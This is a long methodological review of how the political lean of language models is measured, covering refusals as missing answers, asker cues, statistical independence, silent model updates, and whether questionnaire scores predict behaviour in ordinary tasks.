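In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) looked at which news sources six recent models cite when they answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. In some runs, the model's memory contained the sentence "The user identifies as a Republican" or the same sentence with "Democrat". Hagar scored the first three sources cited from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning).

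The table compares the shifts towards left-wing and right-wing users. Each row has its own scale.

| Study | Towards left-wing user | Towards right-wing user | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, average of eight models | 0.63 | 0.41 | A user described as neutral |
| Timoneda, GPT-5.5 on abortion | 1.61 | 1.97 | No information |
| Hagar, average of six models | 0.035 | 0.125 | No memory |

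The asymmetry is reversed in the first study, small in the second and clear in the third, although far less than eightfold. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, six of the eight models moved more for liberals than for conservatives. Unlike Törnberg and Schimmel, they measured movement from the answers given to a user described as neutral. If that description already pulls a left-leaning model towards the centre, the model has less distance left to move for a conservative and more for a liberal. The reversal therefore shows that the asymmetry depends on the starting point, but it doesn't refute Törnberg and Schimmel.

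Hagar suggests that the Democrat memory may have had a weaker effect because the sources already leaned left without any memory, leaving less room to move further left. This can only be part of the explanation, because even the most left-leaning model started at −0.36, far from the limit of −1. Hagar also tested a memory saying that the user was a college professor, one of the most Democratic occupations in the United States. It moved the sources only 0.04 to the left, which was not statistically significant. If models assumed that academics want left-wing answers, as Törnberg and Schimmel suggest, one might expect a larger effect, although choosing sources is a different task from answering a survey.

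These studies also found that the asker can affect whether the model answers at all, which a forced choice between letters tends to hide. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Gemma 4 never took one. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59 percent of the biography prompts, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. When a model answers some users and refuses others, the average of its answers can shift even if no individual answer changes.

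Sycophancy on political questions has limits. All six of Timoneda's systems readily adapted to the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five of them kept the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism. Models would therefore probably accommodate users less on a questionnaire with many questions of fact than on the 500 partisan items that Törnberg and Schimmel selected.

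### Looking inside the model

Asking a model to guess who is asking can't show whether that guess affects its answers, because models' explanations of their own answers are not reliable. Researchers could instead examine the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) used tweets by members of Congress to identify a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing this pattern while the model was writing changed its political answers, sometimes reversing them.

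The pattern comes from texts written by partisans, so it may represent a writer's politics rather than those of a reader the model adapts its answers to. But a researcher could use the same method to test for an imagined asker directly, by finding the pattern that distinguishes Democratic users' prompts from Republican users' prompts and then checking whether the default prompt activates the Democratic side. If it did, and if removing the pattern also removed much of the left lean, that would be good evidence for Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation, whereas if the lean remained, it would have to come from something else.

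## When can two models or two prompts be compared fairly?

Model rankings compare scores across models, while experiments with asker cues compare one model's scores under different prompts. Either way, scores can differ for reasons unrelated to what the models answered, such as unanswered questions or a software update between two runs.

### Missing answers can look like a shift

Suppose a model answers 100 poll questions under the default prompt and is closer to the Democrats on 70 of them. A new prompt makes it decline 25 of those 70 but changes none of its other answers. If the researcher drops the declined questions, the share of answers closer to the Democrats falls from 70 percent to 60 percent (45 of 75), so the model seems to have moved 10 points to the right.

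The apparent shift disappears when the researcher compares only the 75 questions the model answered both times, because 45 of those answers are closer to the Democrats under both prompts. The researcher can also calculate how much the 25 missing answers could matter. The share under the new prompt would be 70 percent if all of them were closer to the Democrats and 45 percent if none were.

The number of missing answers varies widely between studies. Törnberg and Schimmel excluded answers they could not read as one of the options. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) had models respond to 105 political propositions in free text, then used a second model to sort the replies into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental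 health conditions, for example as tenants or coworkers.

| Study | Model | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Six models, default prompt | 6.8% |
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Six models, all six asker conditions | 5.5% |
| Kashif and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, two sets of questions | 52.5% and 75.8% |
| Kashif and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B | 0% |
| Wachter and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.6% |
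| Wachter and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% |

Missing answers can't explain Törnberg and Schimmel's main result. Their analysis of the 500 partisan questions under the default prompt and the two partisan cues includes 8,760 of 9,000 possible answers. If all 240 missing answers belonged to the conservative cue and would have been closer to the Democrats, adding them would raise the average share of such answers under that cue from about 28 to 34 percent. That is still far below the share under the default prompt.

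In Kashif and colleagues' study, by contrast, dropping the refusals would have hidden an important difference. Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans but only 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second set of questions, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The first version of the refusal filter, which searched for phrases such as "I can't", missed 20 of those 58 refusals because they used a curly apostrophe. The refusal rate for North Koreans in that set would have seemed only 1.15 times the rate for Americans, instead of 1.76 times.

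Counting refusals as neutral answers can make a model that often refuses look like a moderate model that answers everything. On Törnberg and Schimmel's PCT scale, a model that averages −1.2 on the propositions it answers would score −0.6 if it declined half of them and each refusal counted as zero. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group next to the score for the answered questions. They also suggest a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer.

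Wachter and colleagues model the two behaviours separately. The first stage estimates how likely a model is to decline proposition $i$:

$$P(\text{decline}_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to decline, $\beta_i$ is the level of that tendency at which a model would decline proposition $i$ half the time, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the proposition separates models that tend to decline from those that don't. A second stage estimates the political lean from the answers the model does give.

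The researchers conclude that ChatGPT is far less biased than earlier studies claimed, because it seldom takes a side. That fairly describes what users of this old model would have seen, but the few answers a cautious model gives can still be one-sided. In the second stage, both standard models fell between versions that the researchers had trained to be liberal and conservative. The range between those versions is wide, so this result doesn't show that the standard models were centrist.

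Missing answers also complicate comparisons between models. If one model declines questions about abortion and another declines questions about taxes, dropping the refusals means the two models are scored on different questions. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, therefore compares each model only with itself when it uses scores that exclude refusals. The prompt can also affect which answers are missing. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), an older Mistral model had more missing answers in one experiment when the prompt mentioned political parties.

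### Weak models can look centrist

A model that ignores the propositions also lands near the centre of the PCT when the researcher averages over reversed answer options. Debevc and colleagues use two measures to detect this, both based on the option to which the model assigns the highest probability for each proposition. Extremeness is the share of propositions for which that option is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Directional agreement is the share for which it points in a particular direction, which is the libertarian left for a model without a persona.

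Random answers give 0.50 on both measures, because two of the four options are "strongly" options and two point in each direction. On the social axis, a model that always gave the same answer could reach a directional agreement of 31/43, or 0.72, because agreeing with the proposition points the same way on 31 of the 43 propositions. Debevc and colleagues therefore calculate directional agreement separately for those 31 and the other 12, then average the two results. A constant answer scores 1 in one group and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.50.

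The table compares the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, with the economic value first and the social value second.

| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.61, 0.57 |
| Directional agreement | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| Directional agreement when told to be a left-wing libertarian | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.94 |

The small model chose a "strongly" option almost four times out of five, and it scored near the centre because those answers cancelled out. A directional agreement of 0.50 doesn't by itself prove that the model ignored the propositions, since a person with evenly mixed views would get the same value. The last row is better evidence, because Gemma 3 1B stayed at 0.50 under every persona Debevc and colleagues tried. A model that understood the propositions should move at least a little when told which side to take.

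Differences in size complicate comparisons between models. Directional agreement on economic propositions rose from the smallest Gemma model to the largest, from 0.50 to 0.56, 0.61 and 0.71. The larger models may lean further left, or they may have the same lean and express it more reliably because they understand the questions better. Before comparing leans, a researcher should check that both models respond to content, for example by giving them personas or negated propositions.

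The party comparison has a similar problem, since evenly spread answers look closest to the most evenly divided group, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

### Different questions, different scores

The choice of questions can affect a model's measured leaning more than the choice of model does. Among Törnberg and Schimmel's six models, the lowest closer-to-Democrat share on the 500 most partisan questions was higher than the highest share on the full set. If one study used the full set and another used the partisan set, the same model would seem to lean differently in each.

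Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same questions for every model, or by reporting results separately for questions with small, medium and large partisan gaps. Readers can then compare results for each group of questions across two studies, even if the studies use different mixtures of questions.

Models scored with different keys are also hard to compare. Multiplying Törnberg and Schimmel's PCT scores by five doesn't turn them into official coordinates, because the two keys weight the propositions differently. GPT-4o was well to the left of Llama 4 Maverick on Törnberg and Schimmel's scale, but to its right on the official economic axis in tests by Sakhawat and colleagues (−2.8 compared with −4.2). The prompts also differed, so the key may not be the only reason for the reversal. If researchers publish each model's answer to every proposition, others can rescore all the models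 with one key and see whether the reversal remains.

### How quickly do party profiles age?

On some subjects, the party answers from 2017 to 2021 that Törnberg and Schimmel used are badly out of date. Axios' *GOP backing for wind and solar is cratering, new poll shows* (2025) reports that 65 percent of Republicans said in 2020 that the country should give priority to renewable energy over fossil fuels, but that by 2025, 67 percent gave priority to fossil fuels. *People increasingly divided on energy priorities as support for renewables declines* (2026) reports that 71 percent did so in a Pew survey from March 2026. Democrats changed much less. Kennedy and Kikuchi, writing for Pew about the same survey, describe Democrats' support for wind and solar power as very high and only slightly lower than earlier in the decade.

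A model that always gives priority to renewables would have been 0.35 from the Republicans in 2020 and about 0.71 from them in 2026. Its measured lean on this question would have grown a lot even though its answer stayed the same. The closer-to-Democrat share would not have changed, because the model would have been nearer to the Democrats in both years.

The share can change when a model's answers are spread over several options. Floodlight's *Support for renewables shrinks as fossil fuel interest grows* reports that support for nuclear power rose from 53 to 69 percent among Republicans and from 37 to 52 percent among Democrats between 2020 and 2025. Consider a model that supports nuclear power in half of its answers:

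| Year of party answers | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 2025 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The same model is closer to the Republicans of 2020 and the Democrats of 2025.

Energy is probably an extreme case. Answers to Pew's question about wealthy people's taxes, for example, hardly moved in more than a decade. Old profiles also do less harm when a researcher compares two models, because both are measured against the same outdated profiles. But a newer model was trained on more recent text, so it may match current opinion better and appear further from both old profiles. A researcher who uses old polls to select divisive questions could also miss some, such as the energy question, which has a much larger partisan gap now than in 2020.

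Researchers can check the effect by calculating the distances with both the old and new answers to questions that Pew has asked repeatedly.

### What counts as an independent observation?

Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 answers but tested only six models. Which of these numbers matters depends on the claim.

To test whether models in general respond more strongly to the conservative cue than to the progressive one, Törnberg and Schimmel treat each model as one observation. If the two cues were interchangeable, each model's difference between them would be equally likely to be positive or negative. For six models there are $2^6 = 64$ equally likely combinations of signs. All six differences were positive, and only this combination and its mirror image give an average at least as far from zero, so

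$$p = \frac{2}{64} \approx 0.031$$

With six models, this test cannot give a p-value below 2/64, or about 0.031, however many questions each model answers. With five models, the minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, so someone who thinks they are similar enough to count as one observation would have only five.

The questions provide much more evidence if the claim is only about these six models. Törnberg and Schimmel also ran the test with each model-question pair as a separate observation, and got a p-value below 0.0001. This is strong evidence of an effect in these models, but the size of the effect in other models is less certain.

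The conservative cue increases the distance to the Democrats by an estimated 0.147, with a reported 95 percent confidence interval from 0.139 to 0.155. That calculation assumes that the cue has the same effect on every model, but the measured effects ranged from 0.089 for GPT-4o to 0.217 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. A simple interval that treats each of the six effects as one observation runs from about 0.09 to 0.21, which is more than seven times as wide.

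Related models can give almost identical answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) compares five chatbot configurations that rated 40 decisions by US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two settings of Claude Opus 5 differed from each other by 0.38 points on average, about as much as each differed from itself when asked again. Other pairs differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Counting the two Opus settings as separate models would add almost no information about chatbots in general.

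Repeating a question doesn't add independent observations. If a model is closer to the Democrats on 60 of 100 questions, the standard error of this share is about 4.9 percentage points. Asking every question ten times gives 1,000 answers, and treating them as independent would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. But if the model gives the same answer each time, the researcher still knows only how it responds to 100 questions. The same applies to paraphrases. Kaplan (2026) wrote six versions of each of 30 questions for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and counted them as 30 observations, not 180.

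A comparison of two models' PCT scores needs no error margin for the choice of questions if the claim is only about the PCT. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on similar questions in general. The 62 propositions are the whole PCT, so the claim that one model scored further left on the PCT concerns a fixed set. The claim that the model is further left on politics in general needs the margin, because it depends on which propositions the test's makers happened to choose.

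### Pairing questions and varying the wording

When two models answer the same questions, their answers to each question are usually closer to the same party, so a fair comparison can pair the answers by question. Suppose one model is closer to the Democrats on 63 percent of 1,540 questions and another on 60 percent. If the researcher treats the two results as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 percentage points, and the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Now suppose the models are closer to different parties on only 10 percent of the questions, with the first closer to the Democrats on 6.5 percent of all questions and the second on 3.5 percent. Pairing the answers then reduces the standard error to 0.8 points, and the same gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

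The calculation takes the difference between the models on each question and uses the standard deviation $s_\Delta$ of these differences:

$$SE = \frac{s_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences whenever a study compares two models, and advises against changing the temperature just to reduce the variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models with one test of whether any of them differ. This is useful for large rankings because 26 models form 325 pairs, and about 16 of those would appear to differ at the 5 percent level even if all the models were the same.

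More questions can't remove the error that comes from using a single wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the sources of error. For a difference between two models, a simplified version is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{QW}^2}{NV}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $V$ the number of wordings. The three variances describe how much the difference between the models varies across questions, across wordings, and across particular combinations of the two. A wording that moves both models equally cancels out. A word like "perceives", which moved one model left and another right, does not.

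Suppose the difference in lean has a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions and 0.02 across wordings, and ignore the third term.

| Questions | Wordings | Calls per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.028 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 0.021 |
| 300 | 5 | 1,500 | 0.015 |

With one wording, the standard error cannot fall below 0.02. Using the same 1,500 calls on fewer questions and more wordings gives a more precise result.

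In Messing's analyses of safety and ideology ratings, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small. On a safety benchmark, the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, while wording accounted for less than 0.5 percent. A study of open-ended political answers should therefore use more than one grader, and a small pilot can show where extra model calls would help most.

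### Models that change without notice

A provider can update a model without changing its name. If a researcher runs the default prompt one week and the conservative cue the next, an update in between will look like an effect of the cue.

Vasilyev found three such changes within a month. In late September 2026, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chat interface, and the average size of the scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5 points. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff date and rated twice as many decisions as having no effect. On five days in the week before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, both settings of Opus 5 gave unusually neutral ratings. At the higher setting, the share of zeros rose from 2.5 to 14 percent. This ended on the day of the release, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused it.

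These changes affected chat interfaces, but programming interfaces can change too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested how ChatGPT handles users with delusional beliefs, found that its behavior through the same programming interface differed dramatically between mid-August and early October. It also found that ChatGPT behaved very differently through the programming interface than through the chat interface. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) reported sudden shifts in models' answers on three dates. One coincided with a known update of GPT-4o, and the other two remained unexplained.

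Dated model versions help where providers offer them, but they don't stay available forever. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users an average answer of 9.2 out of 10 (always legal), while Grok 4.3 gave liberals between 3.9 and 4.7. Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, so this comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the conversations with it.

### A protocol for two models and two prompts

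Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models A and B differ under the default prompt, and whether a conservative asker cue affects them differently. A fair test could look like this:

1. Choose 300 poll questions with recent answers from both parties, 100 each with small, medium and large partisan gaps. Fix the list before testing any model.
2. Write five wordings of the request and present each with the options in normal and reversed order. Both models get every version under both prompts, which makes 12,000 calls.
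3. Mix all the calls in random order over a few days, so that an update can't affect only one prompt. Save every reply with its date and model version.
4. Allow the models to decline, and record declined and unreadable answers separately.
5. Run model A a second time under the default prompt, as if it were a third model. Kaplan calls this a null test. The difference between the two runs should be close to zero, and its size shows how much noise to expect.
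6. For each question and wording, combine the answers from the two option orders and calculate the distances to both parties. Subtract the Democratic distance from the Republican one to get the lean $L$, which is positive when the model is closer to the Democrats. Keep the number of answers the same in every condition, because distributions based on few answers tend to lie further from both parties.
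7. Calculate the differences question by question, using only questions that both models answered under both prompts. For the intervals, use a statistical model that treats both questions and wordings as samples. If a model declines many questions, also calculate the limits for the missing answers.

The effect of the cue on model A is $L_{A,\text{cue}} - L_{A,\text{default}}$, and the same subtraction gives the effect on B. The difference between these two effects shows whether one model adapts more than the other. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

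| Model and prompt | Declined | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, default | 2% | 0.25 | 0.37 | +0.12 |
| A, conservative asker | 3% | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| B, default | 10% | 0.28 | 0.36 | +0.08 |
| B, conservative asker | 40% | 0.29 | 0.35 | +0.06 |

The cue moves model A by −0.20 and model B by only −0.02. But B declines 30 percentage points more questions when a conservative asks, so it does treat this user differently. A table with only the last column would omit the increase in declined questions.

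The small effect on B also needs an interval. If it runs from −0.05 to +0.01, the researcher can conclude only that any rightward shift on the questions B still answers is probably no larger than 0.05, not that the cue has no effect on B's answers.

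## Do the scores predict what a model does in ordinary use?

If a fair comparison shows that one model scores further left than another on the PCT, someone choosing a chatbot for a newsroom or a government office will want to know whether it also writes, advises and classifies further to the left. When psychologists develop a questionnaire for people, they check whether its scores correlate with behaviour and with scores on other questionnaires about the same trait. Only a few studies have run these checks on political tests of language models, and the results are mostly discouraging.

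### Do different questionnaires agree?

Besides the PCT, Sakhawat and colleagues gave their models two other online questionnaires. SapplyValues has 46 propositions and three scales: economy, authority, and progressive versus conservative culture. 8Values has 70 propositions and four scales, including ones for the economy, liberty versus authority, and social progress.

Of the 26 models in the main test, 25 score left of centre on economics in all three questionnaires. The exception, Grok 4, scores just left of centre on the PCT and right of centre on the other two.

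The questionnaires agree less well on how the models compare with each other. Sakhawat and colleagues report that PCT economic scores correlate at 0.92 with those from 8Values and 0.91 with those from SapplyValues. Judging by the p-values, these figures come from the wording experiment, in which seven models answered under ten wordings each. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 5.5 points to the right of the next model on the PCT, and one model that far from the rest can produce a high correlation almost by itself.

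The study also lists the average scores of the 26 models in the main test, so anyone can recalculate the correlations for this larger group. In the table, positive numbers mean the two scales agree in direction (the last row matches left with libertarian).

| Scales compared | Published figure | 26 models | Without Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCT economic and 8Values economic | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
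| PCT economic and SapplyValues economic | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| PCT social and SapplyValues progressive | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| PCT social and SapplyValues authority | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| PCT social and 8Values liberty | – | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| PCT economic and PCT social | – | 0.65 | 0.84 |

If the PCT measured a separate economic outlook, its economic scores should agree more closely with other economic scores than with its own social scores. Without Grok 4, they agree more closely with its social scores. Most of these models seem to differ mainly in how strongly and consistently they give left-libertarian answers, which moves them along both axes. The correlations are imprecise. With 25 models, the 95 percent interval around 0.37 runs from about −0.03 to 0.67.

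Sakhawat and colleagues found that the PCT's social axis is almost uncorrelated with SapplyValues' authority scale but clearly correlated with its progressive scale. They think that for language models the axis mostly measures cultural values rather than attitudes to authority.

The March 2026 version of their paper gives the correlation with progressive values as −0.643 for the raw scores and 0.719 after the researchers made both scales point the same way. The first figure is negative because libertarian scores are low on the PCT and progressive scores are high on SapplyValues. Both figures support a link with progressive values, but they must come from different data, because reversing a scale changes only the sign of a correlation. The first is close to the figure from the 26-model averages, and the second is consistent with the seven-model experiment.

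It's less clear that the PCT is the questionnaire at fault. The PCT puts 25 of the 26 models on the libertarian side, while SapplyValues' authority scale puts 21 on the authoritarian side. The 8Values liberty scale puts 23 on the liberty side, and its scores closely follow the PCT's social axis, so SapplyValues may be the outlier. However, the liberty and progress scores from 8Values have a correlation of 0.86, so it can't separate the two ideas either. A libertarian PCT score is thus weak evidence that a model leans against state power.

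### Judging news, hate speech and sentiment

To see whether the scores predict behaviour, Sakhawat and colleagues had the 26 models rate 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). They compared the ratings with labels from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines the judgements of three media-monitoring organizations. On average, the models rated articles 0.26 points further left than the labels did.

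Part of this shift comes from the labels rather than the models' politics. The labels average slightly right of centre, so a model that rated every article 0 would be about 0.09 points too far left on average. Each article also takes its outlet's label, so a plain weather report from a far-right site counts as far right.

Sakhawat and colleagues also report that the models recognized far-left articles better than far-right ones (19 percent correct compared with 2 percent). But the far-left figure comes from 78 ratings by 26 models, so it covers only about three articles.

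The researchers then ran three regressions to test whether questionnaire scores predicted the models' errors, and found no significant relationship. Only one regression used the PCT, relating the economic score to the size of the errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.855). The published averages allow a more direct check. Across the 26 models, the correlation between the PCT economic score and the average direction of the errors is 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.37 to 0.41. The data therefore show no relationship, but a moderate one is still possible.

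A political lean wouldn't necessarily affect this task. A left-wing media scholar can tell a conservative newspaper from a liberal one. If her politics did distort her judgement, she might well place centrist articles further right than they are, but the models erred in the other direction.

Debevc and colleagues used personas to change models' political leanings and checked whether their judgements changed too. In one task, eight models decided whether a text was hate speech against a particular group. The 13,320 texts covered ten groups, and half of the texts were hateful. Personas had moved Gemma 3 12B across 14 points of the PCT's economic axis, but in this task neither the assigned ideology nor the wording of the persona typically moved the average probability of "hateful" by more than 0.13. For most of the models, the phrasing of the instruction mattered about as much.

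Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B seems to have called texts hateful much more readily when they were about LGBTQ+ people than when they were about Christians. It flagged 96 percent of the hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people but only 60 percent of those about Christians. The published precision figures imply that it also flagged about two thirds of the non-hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people and a quarter of those about Christians. Some differences between target groups, like this one, look political at first.

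But it found only 59 percent of the hateful texts about women, compared with 68 percent for men and 69 percent for white people, which doesn't fit a simple left-wing pattern. The texts also differed between groups. Debevc and colleagues have not yet checked whether the models' default PCT scores are related to such differences.

In their second task, the models decided whether the sentiment towards a debate topic was positive or negative. Every political persona made them less accurate:

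| Persona | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Libertarian | −11.7 |
| Right-wing | −11.1 |
| Left-wing | −9.9 |
| Authoritarian | −9.3 |
| Centrist | −2.6 |

Opposite personas did almost equal damage, so playing a strongly political role seems to have mattered more than which side the role was on. There were only 30 topics, so ten percentage points correspond to three topics.

Both tasks test whether a persona carries over from a questionnaire to other work, but not whether a model that leans left by default behaves differently from one that doesn't.

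### Questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality

The most direct test of whether questionnaires predict models' behaviour is in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), though it is not about party politics. The study gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use on people, and matched each questionnaire with a task that users might give a chatbot.

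| Trait | Questionnaire | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended" | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men |
| Racism | 8 questions about Black Americans | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving to ten US cities |
| Morality | 30 questions on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Give advice on 227 moral dilemmas |

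Scores on the questionnaires were related to each other roughly as they are in people. For instance, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). But with 17 models, a correlation needs to be about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and none of the three correlations that Jung and colleagues tested reached that level.

The questionnaire scores did not predict the models' behaviour. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Models that rejected sexist or racist statements more firmly tended to show more bias in the letters and recommendations. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but wrote the letters with the most gendered wording.

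Jung and colleagues suggest that an openly sexist statement triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The same could apply to the PCT, which includes statements about racial superiority and disabled people having children. A model might reject these because of its safety training but show a different tendency when it summarizes a debate about immigration.

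Model size could also explain part of the negative correlation. Jung and colleagues measured racial bias by how much wealthier the neighbourhoods recommended to white users were than those recommended to Black users. This gap was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B and 2.37 for Gemma 3 27B, and it rose from 0.86 to 3.21 between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models. A model can only steer Black users to Chicago's poorer areas if it has learned something about the city. If larger models have learned more about cities and are also better at recognizing racist statements, they will score lower on the questionnaire and show larger gaps in their recommendations. Among models of similar size, the questionnaire might then predict behaviour better than the overall correlation suggests.

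The measure of sexist behaviour also has a flaw. It compares how often stereotypical words occur in letters for women and for men, but its list of "communal" words contains "her" and "him" and not "his". "Her research" therefore counts as communal language and "his research" does not, so part of every model's score reflects English grammar rather than stereotyping. The models' scores were also close together, between 1.42 and 1.75 (1 means no stereotyping), which left little variation for a questionnaire to predict.

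Finally, some of the questionnaire scores were too unreliable to predict much. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 percent of the sexism statements.

These problems make the negative correlations less surprising, but a good score on such a questionnaire is still no assurance that a model will behave well. It is not yet known whether this also holds for political questionnaires, and Jung and colleagues name political leaning as a subject for further research.

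### Writing and voting advice

People often use chatbots to help them write, and *IssueBench* (2025), a dataset by Röttger and others, tests political bias in that setting. Its makers went through five collections of real conversations between users and chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues, which they framed in three ways each, and 3,916 templates for writing requests. Combining them gives

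$$212 \times 3 \times 3{,}916 = 2{,}490{,}576$$

prompts. A model has an issue bias if it consistently takes the same stance on an issue (for, neutral or against) across many such requests. This design deals with two weaknesses of the PCT, since users supplied the subjects and no single wording can decide the result. It gives a separate result for each issue, though, so someone who wants a single left-right score still has to decide which stances count as left-wing and how much each issue should weigh.

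In tasks closer to ordinary use, such as choosing news sources (Hagar's study) or reacting to politicians' posts (Osman and colleagues' study), the models' average political lean is mostly in the direction the questionnaires would suggest.

A questionnaire can correctly predict which way models lean on average without predicting which models lean further. Suppose ten models all score between −4 and −5 on the economic axis, and all write essays that lean slightly left. The scores match the direction of the essays for all ten, yet the model at −5 may write the most balanced essays, and the correlation between scores and essays could be zero. In that case, the scores would not help a buyer choose among the ten. To find out whether scores can help with such a choice, researchers need to give many models both a questionnaire and a realistic writing test.

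In the Danish study from 2026, the chatbots' own answers to a Danish candidate test were closest to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party on the left, according to the University of Copenhagen. The researchers then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose.

The chatbots over-recommended three parties other than those two: the Red-Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre, and Liberal Alliance, which favours free markets and low taxes. If the chatbots had simply pulled voters towards their own position, they should have over-recommended those two instead. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats, all on the right, as a first choice.

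The advice was therefore clearly biased, but the chatbots' own positions poorly predicted which parties would benefit. This may be because some parties have clearer profiles in the training text, so a model matches voters to them more readily. The university's summary gives no percentages, so the size of the bias is hard to judge.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that a model's ignorance of the political context is a greater risk to legislators than a stable ideological lean. They gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to write the official justification for each. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. However, Lucau and Voicu scored only how close each text came to the official one, so their results can't show whether a model leans.

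### Is there a political position to measure?

A questionnaire may also fail to predict behaviour because what it is meant to measure doesn't exist in the model. Durandard (2025) argues this in *The Broken Compass of Political Alignment*, drawing on the work of Philip Converse, an American political scientist who studied how ordinary people think about politics.

Converse argued in a 1964 essay that politicians and activists hold opinions that fit together, which he called constraint. If you know what a party official thinks about taxes, you can guess what she thinks about welfare and trade unions. Most voters show much less constraint and judge issues one at a time, often by how an issue affects them or people they know.

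Durandard argues that tests like the PCT rest on the assumption that a respondent's opinions are closely connected, as Converse found among political elites. The tests add up answers on many subjects to produce a total that is meant to represent the respondent's ideology. If a voter's opinions are only loosely connected, the total doesn't describe anything that guides her answers. Language models learn from texts by both elites and ordinary people, so their answers may be just as loosely connected. Durandard doesn't think models have beliefs, but he does think their output can carry political content. He recommends open-ended questions about specific issues and names *IssueBench* as a step in this direction.

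A PCT score alone can't establish that a model has a coherent ideology. But researchers can measure constraint, and the larger models have some. In tests by Debevc and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B's economic answers pointed left clearly more often than expected by chance, although over a quarter pointed right.

An average can be informative even without an ideology behind it. If a shopper's basket is full of sweets every week, it's reasonable to expect sweets next week, even if she has no theory of nutrition and decides about each item separately. Likewise, we can learn something about models' answers from three questionnaires that put 25 of 26 models on the economic left.

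The agreement between the questionnaires is less convincing because all three ask for agreement or disagreement with short propositions, so any quirk in how models handle this format could affect them all. The comparison with party supporters is better evidence, because the poll questions have different formats and authors, and most models are on the left there too. But a model's general direction predicts its position on single issues poorly, as the differences between topics in Barmettler's study show.

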